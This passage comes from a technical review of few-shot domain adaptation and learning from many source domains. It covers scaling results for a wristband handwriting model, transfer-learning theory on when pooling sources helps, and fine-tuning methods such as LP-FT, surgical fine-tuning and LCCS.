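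However, the training data for the networks trained on everything included other people doing the target activity, so these results measure transfer to new people rather than to a new activity. When Oppelt and colleagues removed the target activity from training, performance collapsed in some applications. They also report that adding training data without making the sources more varied had no consistent effect, so the larger training set is unlikely to explain the benefit.

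Comparing the pooled network with the average of single-source networks also favours the pooled network if one source is very poor, because that source lowers the average. The memory test was a bad source for driving but a reasonable one for the games, partly because its data included the people and equipment from the gaming sessions. A developer who can't tell in advance which source is poor would benefit from pooling them, even if the pooled network were no better than one trained on the best single source.

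### A wristband trained on thousands of people

None of these three experiments included adaptation to the target, so they can't show how the gain from adaptation changes with the number of source domains. Kaifosh and Reardon treated each person as a domain and measured both the unadapted model's performance and the gain from adaptation.

Electrodes in their wristband pick up the electrical activity of muscles at the wrist. They trained separate models to estimate how fast the wrist is turning, recognise nine hand gestures and transcribe handwriting. For handwriting, people hold their fingers together as if around a pen and write without one.

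The same gesture produces different signals in different people because of their anatomy, the way they move and where the band sits. To measure this, Kaifosh and Reardon trained a separate gesture model for each of 100 people. More recordings substantially improved each model on the person it was trained on, but it stayed poor on other people. For 98% of participants, their own model beat everyone else's. The participants also didn't fall into obvious groups, so a few models, one for each type of person, would probably not have worked.

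#### Error and the number of participants

Training one model on many people did work. For the larger of the two handwriting networks, the fitted character error rate in percent is approximately:

error = 2.1 + 26.1 × N^(−0.36)

N is the number of training participants in hundreds. The formula gives an error rate of 45% with 25 people, 28% with 100, 18% with 400, 12% with 1,600 and 8% with 6,527. Each doubling of the number of participants removes 22% of the error above the 2.1% floor. The floor is an extrapolation, since no model's error rate came close to it.

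The gesture curve is similar. Each doubling of the number of participants removes 21% of the part of the error that depends on that number. For wrist speed, each doubling removes only 3%, but that experiment stopped at about 130 people, too few to say much about the long-run trend.

In the random-effects table, the unadapted error barely changes after 20 source domains, but the handwriting error was still falling after several thousand. A better estimate of the average person can't explain that continued improvement, so the network was probably learning features that depend less on who is wearing the band. Kaifosh and Reardon found signs of this inside the gesture network. With each layer, the gesture accounted for more of the variation in the network's features, while differences between people and between band positions accounted for no more, and sometimes less.

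Larger groups also supplied correspondingly more data. The group of 25, for example, supplied 1,900 minutes of handwriting, or 76 minutes per person. We therefore can't tell from the curves whether training on 6,527 people is better than training on a smaller group who each record for longer.

#### Personalising the handwriting model

Kaifosh and Reardon then personalised the larger network for 40 people who were not in its training data. For each person, they updated all the network's weights on 1 to 20 minutes of that person's labelled writing and tested it on three other sessions from the same person. These covered writing on a surface, on the leg while seated and on the leg while standing.

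The 16% improvement is the relative reduction in the group's median error when the model trained on the most people was adapted with 20 minutes of each person's data. From an error rate of about 8%, that is a drop of roughly 1.3 percentage points. Kaifosh and Reardon also calculated each person's relative improvement under the same conditions, and the median was 8.35%. The two figures can differ because the first compares the group's median error before and after adaptation, while the second summarises individual changes.

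For models trained on fewer people, they express the benefit as the amount of other people's data that would have reduced the error equally. Putting those amounts into the fitted formula gives approximate error rates:

| People in training | Personal data | Error before | Error after | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 20 minutes | 45% | 22% | 23 |
| 200 | 1 minute | 22% | 18% | 4 |
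| 6,527 | 20 minutes | 8% | 7% | 1.3 |

The gain from the same 20 minutes falls from about 23 points to little more than one. The 25-person model gains the most but ends up only about as accurate as an unadapted model trained on 210 people. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale with the PACS sketches, where the model that started out more accurate gained less from ten shots but finished ahead.

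Personal data also became harder to replace. For the 25-person model, 20 minutes of the user's data helped as much as 14,000 minutes from other people, a ratio of 700 to 1. For the 200-person model, a single minute of the user's data helped as much as about 14,000 minutes from others. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first minute probably helps more than the average of twenty. But they fit the shape of the curve: as it flattens, matching even a small gain from personal data takes far more data from other people.

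The size of the adjustment shrank too. Kaifosh and Reardon searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for three of the models and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, the rate for the 6,527-person model is about a tenth of that for the 25-person model. The weighting formula similarly implies that the model should move less towards the new data when t² is smaller.

A new user who follows this procedure may gain less than the experiment suggests. The personal data were phrases drawn at random from all of a participant's remaining sessions, so even a short sample could include several band positions and postures. Twenty minutes recorded in one sitting would be less varied. The improvement was also measured on recorded data rather than in live use. In live tests, new users wrote a median of 20.9 words per minute with the generic model, and the paper doesn't report how much personalisation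 would raise this.

#### Who gains, and whether the result transfers

People for whom the generic model worked badly gained the most from personalisation, even in relative terms, so average gains understate how much it can help them. Across the generic models, the correlation between a person's initial error rate and their relative improvement was between 0.45 and 0.71. With the best model, personalisation helped 88% of participants, but some who already had low error rates got slightly worse results.

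A model personalised for one person usually performs worse than the generic model for anyone else. When Kaifosh and Reardon adapted the best generic model to one person and tested it on another, it beat the generic model in only 7% of pairs. The typical participant's error rate was 8.9% higher, in relative terms, with other people's personalised models. People sharing a wristband would each need their own personalised model, and guests would use the generic one.

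### New classes from many datasets

When the target also has new classes, the model has to learn features from the source data that can distinguish classes it has never seen. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a wider range of training data helps. It combined ten image datasets and trained few-shot methods either on ImageNet alone or on eight of the datasets, including ImageNet. The test classes were always new. The other two datasets, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, were used only for testing.

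These are some of the accuracies for prototypical networks:

| Test dataset | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on eight datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 60.0 | 79.6 |
| Aircraft | 53.1 | 71.1 |
| Quick drawings | 49.0 | 64.9 |
| ImageNet | 50.5 | 44.5 |
| Traffic signs (never in training) | 47.1 | 46.5 |
| MSCOCO (never in training) | 41.0 | 39.9 |

The wider training raised accuracy by 16 to 20 points on characters, aircraft and drawings. It changed accuracy by less than 2 points on the four remaining datasets (birds, textures, fungi and flowers). Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 6 points, perhaps because ImageNet then supplied only a fraction of the training tasks.

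The large gains were all on datasets whose other classes the model had seen in training. On the two datasets that neither model had trained on, training on eight datasets gave slightly worse results than training on one. As in Oppelt and colleagues' experiment, the benefit came mainly from including the target's domain in training. Two test datasets are too few to rule out a benefit for other new domains, and ImageNet is already so varied that adding seven more datasets may help little with ordinary photographs.

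For new classes, the table shows how much accuracy different features give with the same support examples, but it can't show the gains from adaptation. On handwritten characters, for instance, the wider training halved the error rate without extra support examples.

Prato, Guiroy and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers*, varied the amount of training data instead of the number of datasets. Few-shot performance on new classes, whether from the training domain or a different one, improved approximately as a power law, the same kind of curve that describes the wristband results. More training data can therefore keep making a fixed number of support examples more useful, but with diminishing returns. The curves don't show what a more diverse training set of the same size would do.

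### When a model learns to adapt to new tasks

Some models learn how to adapt from their training tasks. With too few tasks, such a model may learn only to identify which training task it has been given. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, found this in small transformers, the type of network used in language models.

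Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of tasks. Each task is a list of eight numbers, w. The transformer receives up to 16 example pairs (x, y) in its prompt, where y is w·x plus noise, and must predict y for the next x. This is in-context learning, so the transformer's weights stay fixed while it adapts to the examples. All the transformers were trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on more tasks saw fewer sequences from each.

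They compared the transformers with two standard procedures. One assumes that the new task is identical to one of the M training tasks. It predicts with a weighted average of the stored lists w₁ to w_M, where each list's weight depends on how well it fits the examples:

weight of task i ∝ exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance. The other procedure is ridge regression, which ignores the stored tasks and finds the w that minimises:

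Σ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²‖w‖²

For example, suppose each task has a single slope, the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3, and the new task has a slope of 5. As examples accumulate, the procedure that relies on stored tasks puts more and more weight on a slope of 3, so its estimate stays at least 2 too low. The ridge regression estimate approaches 5.

With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the procedure that relies on stored tasks and did badly on new ones. Between about 16,000 and 33,000 training tasks, their behaviour shifted towards ridge regression, and they could then solve new tasks from examples nearly as well as it does. They could do this because they no longer looked for a match among their training tasks, although that would still have been the best method for those tasks.

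Training on more tasks therefore made the support examples more useful here. A method that stores solutions to its training tasks can use examples only to choose among those solutions, so more examples soon stop improving its performance on an unfamiliar task.

The threshold number of tasks shouldn't be applied to cameras or hospitals, because Raventós and colleagues drew their tasks independently at random. Knowing one task therefore doesn't help predict another, whereas real domains usually have a lot in common. The fitted curve for the wristband falls smoothly from 25 people onwards. The wristband model also adapts by fine-tuning, which can move its weights towards a new user even if nobody in the training data was similar.

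## Can a learner find out which sources are useful?

A learner can't always find out which sources are useful, and sometimes it doesn't need to. If all the sources depend on the same few features, it can pool them without sorting good from bad. If the sources differ in quality, sometimes no algorithm can do as well as one that knows which are good. These are worst cases, and most require either a huge number of sources or very few examples from each.

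### When all sources share the same features

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, studied a favourable case. Each source task is to predict a number from d input measurements. Only k combinations of those measurements matter, and they are the same k in every task, but each task weights them differently. The learner works in two steps:

1. It fits all T source tasks together to find the k shared combinations, giving each task its own weights.
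2. It keeps the combinations fixed and fits k new weights to m examples from the target, which amounts to last-layer retraining.

With n examples per source task, and leaving out constants, the noise variance and a logarithmic factor, the bound is:

excess error ≲ kd/(nT) + k/m

The first term is the error in learning the shared features, and the second is the error in fitting the target's own weights. Without source data, a learner would have to fit all d weights to the target examples, with an error of about d/m.

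Suppose k = 10, d = 1,000, n = 1,000, T = 100 and m = 50. Without sources, the error would be about 20. With them, the formula gives:

| Data | Shared features | Target weights | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Twice as many source tasks | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Ten times as many source tasks | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Twice as many target examples | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

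Increasing the target examples from 50 to 100 helps more than adding 900 source tasks, because source data can reduce only the first term. These numbers only illustrate the formula, since the proof requires n to be well above d.

The proof also assumes that the source inputs vary in every direction that the target inputs do, and that the source tasks together use all k features. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) explains why the second assumption is necessary. If no source task uses a feature, the source data contain no information about it, however many examples there are. Xue and colleagues' counterexample to PRO² relied on the same kind of gap.

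The bound holds on average over possible targets. For the hardest possible target, Du and colleagues prove a weaker bound, k²d/(nT) + k²/n + k/m. The middle term, k²/n, doesn't shrink as source tasks are added.

Tripuraneni and colleagues use a different algorithm. The first term of their bound is k times larger, but their method works with only a handful of examples per source task, as long as there are roughly d × k tasks or more. That is too few examples to learn any one task, but combined across tasks they are enough to learn the shared features. The analysis also indicates that if the source examples don't outnumber the target examples by much more than k² to 1, the learned features may be so inaccurate that the learner would do better without them.

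*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extends the result to more general features and losses. Once the learner has accurate features, the number of target examples it needs depends only on how complex the final, task-specific step is.

### What a source is worth

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, study two-class classification and assume instead that the same classifier is best for every source and for the target. Some sources still provide much less information about that classifier than others.

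They measure this with a transfer exponent, ρ. A source has transfer exponent ρ if every classifier satisfies:

excess error on the target ≤ C × (excess error on the source)^(1/ρ)

Excess error is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best classifier, and C is a constant. With ρ = 1, a classifier that is nearly optimal on the source is also nearly optimal on the target. With ρ = 3 and C = 1, a classifier with an excess error of 0.001 on the source could have an excess error as high as 0.1 on the target. If ρ is infinite, a low excess error on the source doesn't guarantee a low one on the target.

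A source with n examples is worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples. A million source examples are worth about a million target examples at ρ = 1, a thousand at ρ = 2 and a hundred at ρ = 3.

One of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples shows where this comes from. Suppose a learner must find the threshold that separates two classes on a line. Target examples are spread evenly along the line, but source examples become rare near the threshold, and the share of them within distance x of it is proportional to x^ρ. The closest of n source examples is then about n^(−1/ρ) away. For a million source examples and ρ = 3, the distance is about 0.01, as it would be for the closest of 100 evenly spread examples. The rest of the million are too far from the threshold to help locate it.

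Swapping source and target changes ρ. Evenly spread examples locate the threshold well for either distribution, so ρ = 1 when they come from the source. A symmetric measure of distance can't capture this difference.

### The best possible use of many sources

If a learner knew every source's ρ, it could rank the sources from closest to most distant and choose how many to pool. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved how well such a learner can do in the worst case, which statisticians call the minimax rate. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is:

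excess error ≈ the minimum over t of (examples in the t closest sources)^(−1/((2 − β)ρ̄))

Here ρ̄ is the average ρ of those t sources, weighted by the number of examples from each. The target's own examples count as a source with ρ = 1. The parameter β describes label noise and ranges from 0, which allows any amount of noise, to 1, which means low noise. With m target examples alone, the error falls as 1/√m at β = 0 and as 1/m at β = 1.

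Adding a source enlarges the pool but can also raise ρ̄. Suppose β = 0, there are no target examples, and every source has 1,000 examples. Ten sources have ρ = 1 and ten thousand have ρ = 3. If the learner pools only the ten close sources, the formula gives 10,000^(−1/2) = 0.01. If it pools all the sources, it has about a thousand times as much data, but ρ̄ rises to almost 3 and the formula gives about 0.07.

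Distant sources can do harm even though they share the target's best classifier, because their labels are noisy. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove this for a constructed source and target. With β = 0, 100 target examples and 80,000 source examples, the pooled classifier's expected excess error on the target is at least 0.25, compared with an error on the order of 0.1 from the target examples alone. As a rough calculation, if the source's labels are almost coin flips, one label will typically outnumber the other by about √80,000 ≈ 280 by chance, which is enough to outweigh 100 correct labels.

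### A few good sources among many noisy ones

In practice, the learner doesn't know the transfer exponents. Hanneke and Kpotufe's no-free-lunch theorem shows that without them, a learner can lose all the benefit of the source data.

In their construction, the only unknown is the correct label of one input. A few good sources always show that input with its correct label. Many noisy sources show it rarely, and label it correctly only slightly more than half the time. Each source provides n examples.

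A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the difficulty. Let n = 5, with 100 good sources and 3.2 million noisy ones that always show the input and label it by coin flip. Every good source gives five correct labels. Each noisy source has a 1 in 32 chance of giving five correct labels and the same chance of giving five wrong ones, so about 100,000 noisy sources fall into each group. The difference between the two groups varies by about 450 from chance alone, much more than the 100 that the good sources add. The best available strategy is to go with the larger group, which is right only about 59% of the time. A learner that could identify one good source would be right every time.

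According to the theorem, no algorithm without such knowledge can guarantee a better rate than the target examples alone allow, once there are enough sources. But a learner that knows only the ranking of the sources can reach any desired accuracy on the same problems if there are enough good sources.

The proof requires n, the number of examples per source, to be below 2/β − 1. This allows at most two examples per source at β = 0.5 and 18 at β = 0.1. Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore left open whether a learner could tell good sources from bad ones if each source had more examples.

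### More examples from each source

Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, proved that larger sources aren't always enough. In their construction, the better sources are noisy too, only less so than the others, and there are no target examples. The result holds for any n, but the number of sources T must be at least n^(nβ/(1 − β)). At β = 0.5, that is n multiplied by itself n times:

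| Examples per source | Sources required at β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 10 billion |

The title of their paper suggests a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports. The best rate an uninformed learner can reach in this construction is (n√T)^(−1/(2 − β)), which still improves as sources are added. With β = 0.5, ten examples per source and ten billion sources, the error is about 0.0001. A learner that knew which 4.6 million sources were better could reach an error at least 13 times lower. The uninformed learner misses the ideal rate but still gains a great deal from the sources, and pooling all the data comes within a logarithmic factor of its best rate.

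Pooling isn't always the best choice, however. Hanneke and Xu also consider a case where one source is informative and the many others have labels that are pure coin flips. Once there are several times as many sources as examples in each, wrong labels can outnumber right ones in the pooled data by chance, and the pooled classifier's error stops falling. A better algorithm checks each source separately and rules out any classifier that does significantly worse than the best one on that source. The informative source is then enough to rule out the wrong answer, even though the coin-flip sources rule out nothing, and the error falls as 1/n. A learner can therefore find a useful source without help if that source has enough examples and clear enough labels to stand out by itself.

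When there are few sources, with T growing no faster than a power of log n, pooling is close to the ideal rate because even a single good source makes up a reasonable share of the data. For numbers of sources between this and exponentially many, it is not yet known whether an uninformed learner can match an informed one.

#### How often does this matter?

These theorems show that hard collections of sources exist, but not how common they are. Most real datasets are far from meeting the conditions in the proofs. For example, iWildCam has 243 training cameras, so Hanneke and Xu's condition, taken literally, would allow at most three images per camera at β = 0.5, or 17 at β = 0.1. The theorems are therefore compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, who found that the gap between training and target error usually shrank as they added source domains. Real sources can also fail in a way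 the theorems don't cover, because different domains may need different classifiers.

### When two sources disagree

Two sources can be enough to cause problems if they lead to different estimates. In *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, Chakraborty and Maity (2026) study the estimation of d parameters, such as regression coefficients, when each source's true parameters may differ from the target's by an unknown amount. They compare the squared error of a learner that doesn't know these differences with that of one that knows how large each could be. The intrinsic cost of adaptation is their term for the worst-case ratio of the first error to the second, minimised over all possible methods.

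With one source, the penalty for not knowing whether it is useful is at most a logarithmic factor. With a fixed number of two or more sources, the penalty is about the larger of 1 and n/(dm), where n is the number of examples per source and m is the number from the target.

The formula makes sense in a case where one source matches the target exactly and the other is slightly off. The informed learner uses the right source and has a squared error of about d/n. The uninformed learner sees that the sources disagree but needs the target examples to tell which one matches. The m target examples can only resolve a squared difference of about 1/m along the line between the two sources, so its squared error can be about 1/m, which is n/(dm) times the informed learner's.

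For example, let d = 10, m = 20 and n = 20,000. The informed learner's squared error is about 0.0005, and the uninformed learner's is about 0.05, 100 times as large. But the target examples alone would give an error of d/m = 0.5, so the sources still reduce the uninformed learner's error tenfold. The gap between the two learners grows with the size of the sources, because more source data improves the informed learner's estimate without helping the uninformed learner choose among sources.

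A simple test on the target examples can exclude a source that is far from the target, so such a source does less harm than one that is close enough to seem useful but isn't.

### What helps the learner choose

A ranking is often enough. Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure for a ranked list needs neither the transfer exponents nor the noise level:

1. It forms a pool from the closest source, then from the closest two, and so on.
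2. For each pool, it keeps every classifier whose error there isn't significantly worse than the best.
3. It returns any classifier that it kept for all the pools.

This reaches the minimax rate up to constants and logarithmic factors. The ranking can contain mistakes, as long as they don't move sources across the best cut-off. An ecologist might rank cameras by how similar their surroundings are to the new site, and a developer whose data drift over time might rank sources by date.

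A learner doesn't need to rank the sources if the labels are clean. Pooling all the sources is nearly optimal at β = 1, which includes the case where every label is correct. Distant sources may add little, but their labels don't outweigh those from useful sources. Pooling also works well at any noise level if a fixed share of the data, such as half, comes from good sources. Both results assume that the same classifier is best in every domain.

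Chakraborty and Maity show that when sources have different answers, knowing either their order or that they fall into a small number of clusters makes adaptation easier. Some problems may not have such clusters. The wristband users in Kaifosh and Reardon's study, for instance, didn't fall into obvious groups.

### How many examples does each domain need?

Someone building a training set has to decide between more domains and more examples from each. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes two criteria for this. With T domains and a desired error ε, the first requires the number of examples per domain to satisfy:

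n ≥ χ/(2ε²T) + V/ε

The constant χ depends on the largest possible loss and the required confidence. V depends on how complex the classifiers are and how noisy the labels are. Only the first term shrinks as the number of domains grows, so the criterion always requires at least V/ε examples per domain. The second criterion has the same minimum, but replaces part of the first term with a quantity that depends on the variance of the loss, so it requires fewer examples when that variance is small.

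The next table uses the constants from Zheng's illustration, with ε = 0.1. It also gives the number of examples at which each underlying bound reaches 0.1.

| Domains | First criterion | First bound reaches 0.1 | Second criterion | Second bound reaches 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 971 | 1,941 | 572 | 1,133 |
| 10 | 142 | 275 | 102 | 188 |
| 100 | 59 | 91 | 55 | 77 |
| No limit | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

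The criteria are too low by up to a factor of two, because Zheng drops a positive term when solving for n. So a dataset that barely meets them isn't guaranteed to achieve the stated error.

The proof has a more serious problem. Zheng allows each domain to have its own best classifier, but then assumes that one classifier trained on all the domains has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each domain. The reverse is true, because a classifier fitted to one domain has the lowest possible training loss there, and a shared classifier can at best equal it. The step holds only if one classifier fits every domain as well as that domain's own classifier does.

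Even if the proof were sound, it wouldn't show that domains with fewer than V/ε examples are useless. That minimum comes from bounding the error of classifiers that are each trained on a single domain, and a learner that pools data across domains doesn't have to train such classifiers. Tripuraneni and colleagues' result for linear features has no such minimum, since a few examples per task are enough when many tasks share the same features.

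The criteria also concern only the training domains. Zheng's bound for new domains adds a term for the difference between source and target distributions, which more source data cannot reduce. That term alone is 0.42 in his numerical example, and he reports no experiments comparing the bounds with real errors.

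## Which part of the model should a small support set change?

The best part to change depends on what the shift has changed. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, adapted a large image model to a new hospital in the Camelyon17 dataset using 100 labelled images. Changing only the model's first layer raised accuracy by 9.4 points, while changing only its last three blocks of layers raised it by 1.3. On FMoW's satellite images from Africa, with one labelled image per class, changing only the last three blocks raised accuracy by 9.4 points, and changing only the first layer raised it by 0.5. On both datasets, the gain from full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, fell between those from the other two methods.

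### Why the number of free weights matters

Even last-layer retraining can fit accidental details of a small support set, and full fine-tuning adjusts far more weights. ResNet-18, a small network, has 12 million weights, while a 5-shot support set on Camelyon17 has ten images.

Freezing weights involves the same trade-off as keeping fewer features in PRO². It reduces the error from a small sample but adds bias if the frozen weights needed to change.

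The number of free weights is only a rough guide to the risk, because a developer can also limit how much those weights change. A low learning rate, few updates or a penalty on large changes can keep millions of free weights close to their starting values.

### How full fine-tuning can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied a common procedure in which a developer takes a pre-trained network, attaches a new last layer (the head) with random weights, and trains everything together. They argue that this can damage features that were already good:

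1. Training changes the features only along directions that appear in the tuning inputs.
2. The head starts out wrong, so the head and these features change together until they fit the tuning data.
3. Inputs in other directions keep their old features, but now pass through a head that no longer suits them.

For example, suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and the network predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are feature weights and v is the head. Pre-training has found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the right head is v = 1. Every tuning example has x₂ = 0, so b₂ has no effect on the training error and never changes.

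Training stops when v × b₁ = 1, but many pairs of values satisfy this. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays constant during training, so the head's starting value determines where training ends:

| Starting head | Final head | Final b₁ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

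Both predictions should be 1. All three networks fit the tuning data perfectly, but only the one that started with the right head also predicts (0, 1) correctly. Stopping early wouldn't help the other two, because their heads never reach 1 during training.

### Training the head first

The last row of the table shows a possible remedy, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT, for "linear probing then fine-tuning". The developer first trains the head on frozen features, then trains all the weights. The head starts the second stage close to the right value, so that stage should change the features less.

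Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on six tuning datasets and ten shifted test sets. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Method | Test images from the tuning domain | Test images from other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning beat head-only training on only two of the ten shifted test sets, and both were designed to resemble the tuning data closely. Using the shifted test data to choose when to stop training raised full fine-tuning's average to only 61.3%, as the theory predicts.

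Other evidence for the explanation is weaker. On Living17, full fine-tuning moved the features of images from the tuning domain by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The tuning-domain features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, so distortion may not account for the whole drop in accuracy. The proof that LP-FT avoids distortion applies only when the features are perfect, and in that case training the head alone would be enough.

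LP-FT is 9.6 points better than full fine-tuning when the queries come from a domain that is missing from the support set, but only 0.6 points better when the support set includes that domain (the table's first column of results). The smaller advantage applies to an ecologist who labels photographs from a new camera and then classifies more photographs from the same camera.

These tuning sets were also large, with about 20,000 to more than a million images. A support set of ten images can't cover all the variation even in its own domain, so distortion could also matter for queries from that domain. Kumar and colleagues cite Kornblith and colleagues, who found that head-only training could do better than full fine-tuning with very few examples, but that full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once each class had more than 30 examples.

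When the target and source have the same classes, the developer can keep the source model's trained head, which removes the main cause of distortion in this argument. This may partly explain why full fine-tuning improved accuracy with one label per class in the Office31 and OfficeHome tests.

### Changing one block at a time

Even when the head is already good, training it along with the feature weights can cause errors. Suppose the source data in the two-dimensional example had varied only along x₁, leaving b₁ = 1, v = 1 and b₂ = 0, and the support set contains only inputs along x₂. Training the feature weights alone raises b₂ to 1, which makes the network correct on all inputs. Training the head as well ends at b₂ = 0.79 and v = 1.27. The network then fits the new inputs, but its prediction for (1, 0) rises from the correct value of 1 to 1.27.

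Lee, Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Their result applies when the support set has enough examples to cover the new directions but too few to cover all the old ones.

They then tested surgical fine-tuning, their term for updating one block of layers and freezing the rest. They trained each network on its source data, tuned each block separately on labelled target images, and compared the results with full fine-tuning. The number of target images ranged from 400 on Waterbirds and CelebA to 5,000 on ImageNet-C. The next table gives accuracies in percent, and its last column gives the position of the best block for each kind of shift.

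| Dataset | What changes | Unadapted | All weights | Best block | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-C | Image quality | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| ImageNet-C | Image quality | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First |
| Living17 | Kinds of animal within each class | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle |
| Entity-30 | Kinds of object within each class | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | Labels, in reverse order | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last |
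| Waterbirds | Link between bird and background | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last |

The pattern makes sense if each block has a different function. Blur and noise change small details, which the first layers process. If those layers can correct for these changes, the later layers work as before. When the labels are reversed, so that class 0 becomes class 9, the features are still right and only the last layer has to change.

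Lee, Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in another experiment by damaging the network instead of the images. They added noise to the weights of one block of a CIFAR-10 network, then tuned each block separately. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for tuning everything and 33.7% for tuning the last layer. But when the noise was in the last layer, tuning the block before it worked just as well (92.0%) as tuning the last layer itself (91.8%).

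Full fine-tuning still provides most of the gain in the table above. On CIFAR-C, it gains 27.3 points, compared with 30.2 for the best block. On Living17, the two differ by only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The choice of which weights to tune mattered more when Lee, Chen and colleagues repeated the Living17 test with CLIP. Tuning a middle block reached 86.1%, tuning all weights reached 77.3%, and tuning the last layer reached 72.6%.

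Few-shot adaptation typically uses smaller support sets than these, but tuning only the first block also worked best on CIFAR-C with one image per class. Its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of images grew, as one would expect if freezing the other layers helps mainly by reducing noise.

#### Finding the right block

Picking the best block takes extra labels. On Camelyon17, Lee, Chen and colleagues used another 100 labelled images from the new hospital to choose settings, doubling the number of labels they used.

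They also tried to choose which layers to tune using only the support set. Their best method, Auto-RGN, divides the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights and gives layers with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. A large ratio suggests that the layer needs to change a lot to fit the new data. On CIFAR-C, tuning the best block beat full fine-tuning by 2.9 points, and Auto-RGN achieved 1.5 points of that gain. On CIFAR-Flip it achieved 1.8 of 7.9 points, and on Waterbirds and CelebA it gained nothing over full fine-tuning.

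A developer may do better by choosing which layers to adapt based on what has changed. Adapting the early layers may suit a new microscope stain, while last-layer retraining may suit a misleading background. The choice is harder for a new camera trap, which usually brings several changes at once.

### Adjusting normalisation with a few coefficients

Zhang and colleagues change far fewer numbers. Their method, LCCS (for "linear combination coefficients for batch normalisation statistics"), adjusts the averages and spreads that a network uses to rescale its features. Replacing these with values from the support set is risky when the set is small, so LCCS learns how to combine the old and new values:

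new average = a × source average + b × support average

It combines the spreads in the same way using two more coefficients, which makes four per normalisation layer and 80 in the whole of ResNet-18. The method has two stages:

1. It tries eleven blends, from all source to all support in steps of 0.1, using the same blend in every layer. It keeps the one with the lowest error on the support set.
2. It then adjusts each layer's coefficients separately by gradient descent on the labelled support images.

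If the source average of a feature is 10 and the support average is 14, a blend that gives the support average 30% of the weight is 11.2. This is like moving a fraction w of the way towards the support set in the random-effects model.

LCCS can also use more coefficients by including the main ways the support images differ. On VisDA, Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-101 to test several versions that kept the source classifier. The next table gives average precision in percent.

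| Numbers that can change | 1-shot | 5-shot | 10-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| 1 (the blend) | 65.9 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| 416 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| 2,704 to 25,168, rising with the number of shots | 67.8 | 69.5 | 72.5 |

The version with a single coefficient gains 1.2 points with one shot but stops improving after five shots, while the versions with more coefficients keep improving. PRO² shows the same trade-off between noise and bias.

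Zhang and colleagues also compared LCCS with methods that change other parts of the network. For PACS, they started from the model trained with MixStyle, and for VisDA, they again reported average precision.

| What changes | PACS, 1-shot | PACS, 10-shot | Camelyon17, 1-shot | Camelyon17, 10-shot | VisDA, 1-shot | VisDA, 10-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 83.1 | 83.1 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
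| Last layer | 82.5 | 83.8 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.6 | 77.4 |
| All layers except the last | 83.6 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 88.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| All weights, with a penalty on their size | 84.4 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 89.5 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Batch-norm scales and shifts | 79.0 | 85.4 | 72.6 | 90.1 | 59.1 | 74.9 |
| LCCS | 84.4 | 88.8 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 67.8 | 79.2 |

The Camelyon17 results agree with those of Lee, Chen and colleagues. The shift is mainly in how the tissue looks. Retraining the last layer gains almost nothing, while every method that changes earlier layers gains 18 to 20 points with ten shots.

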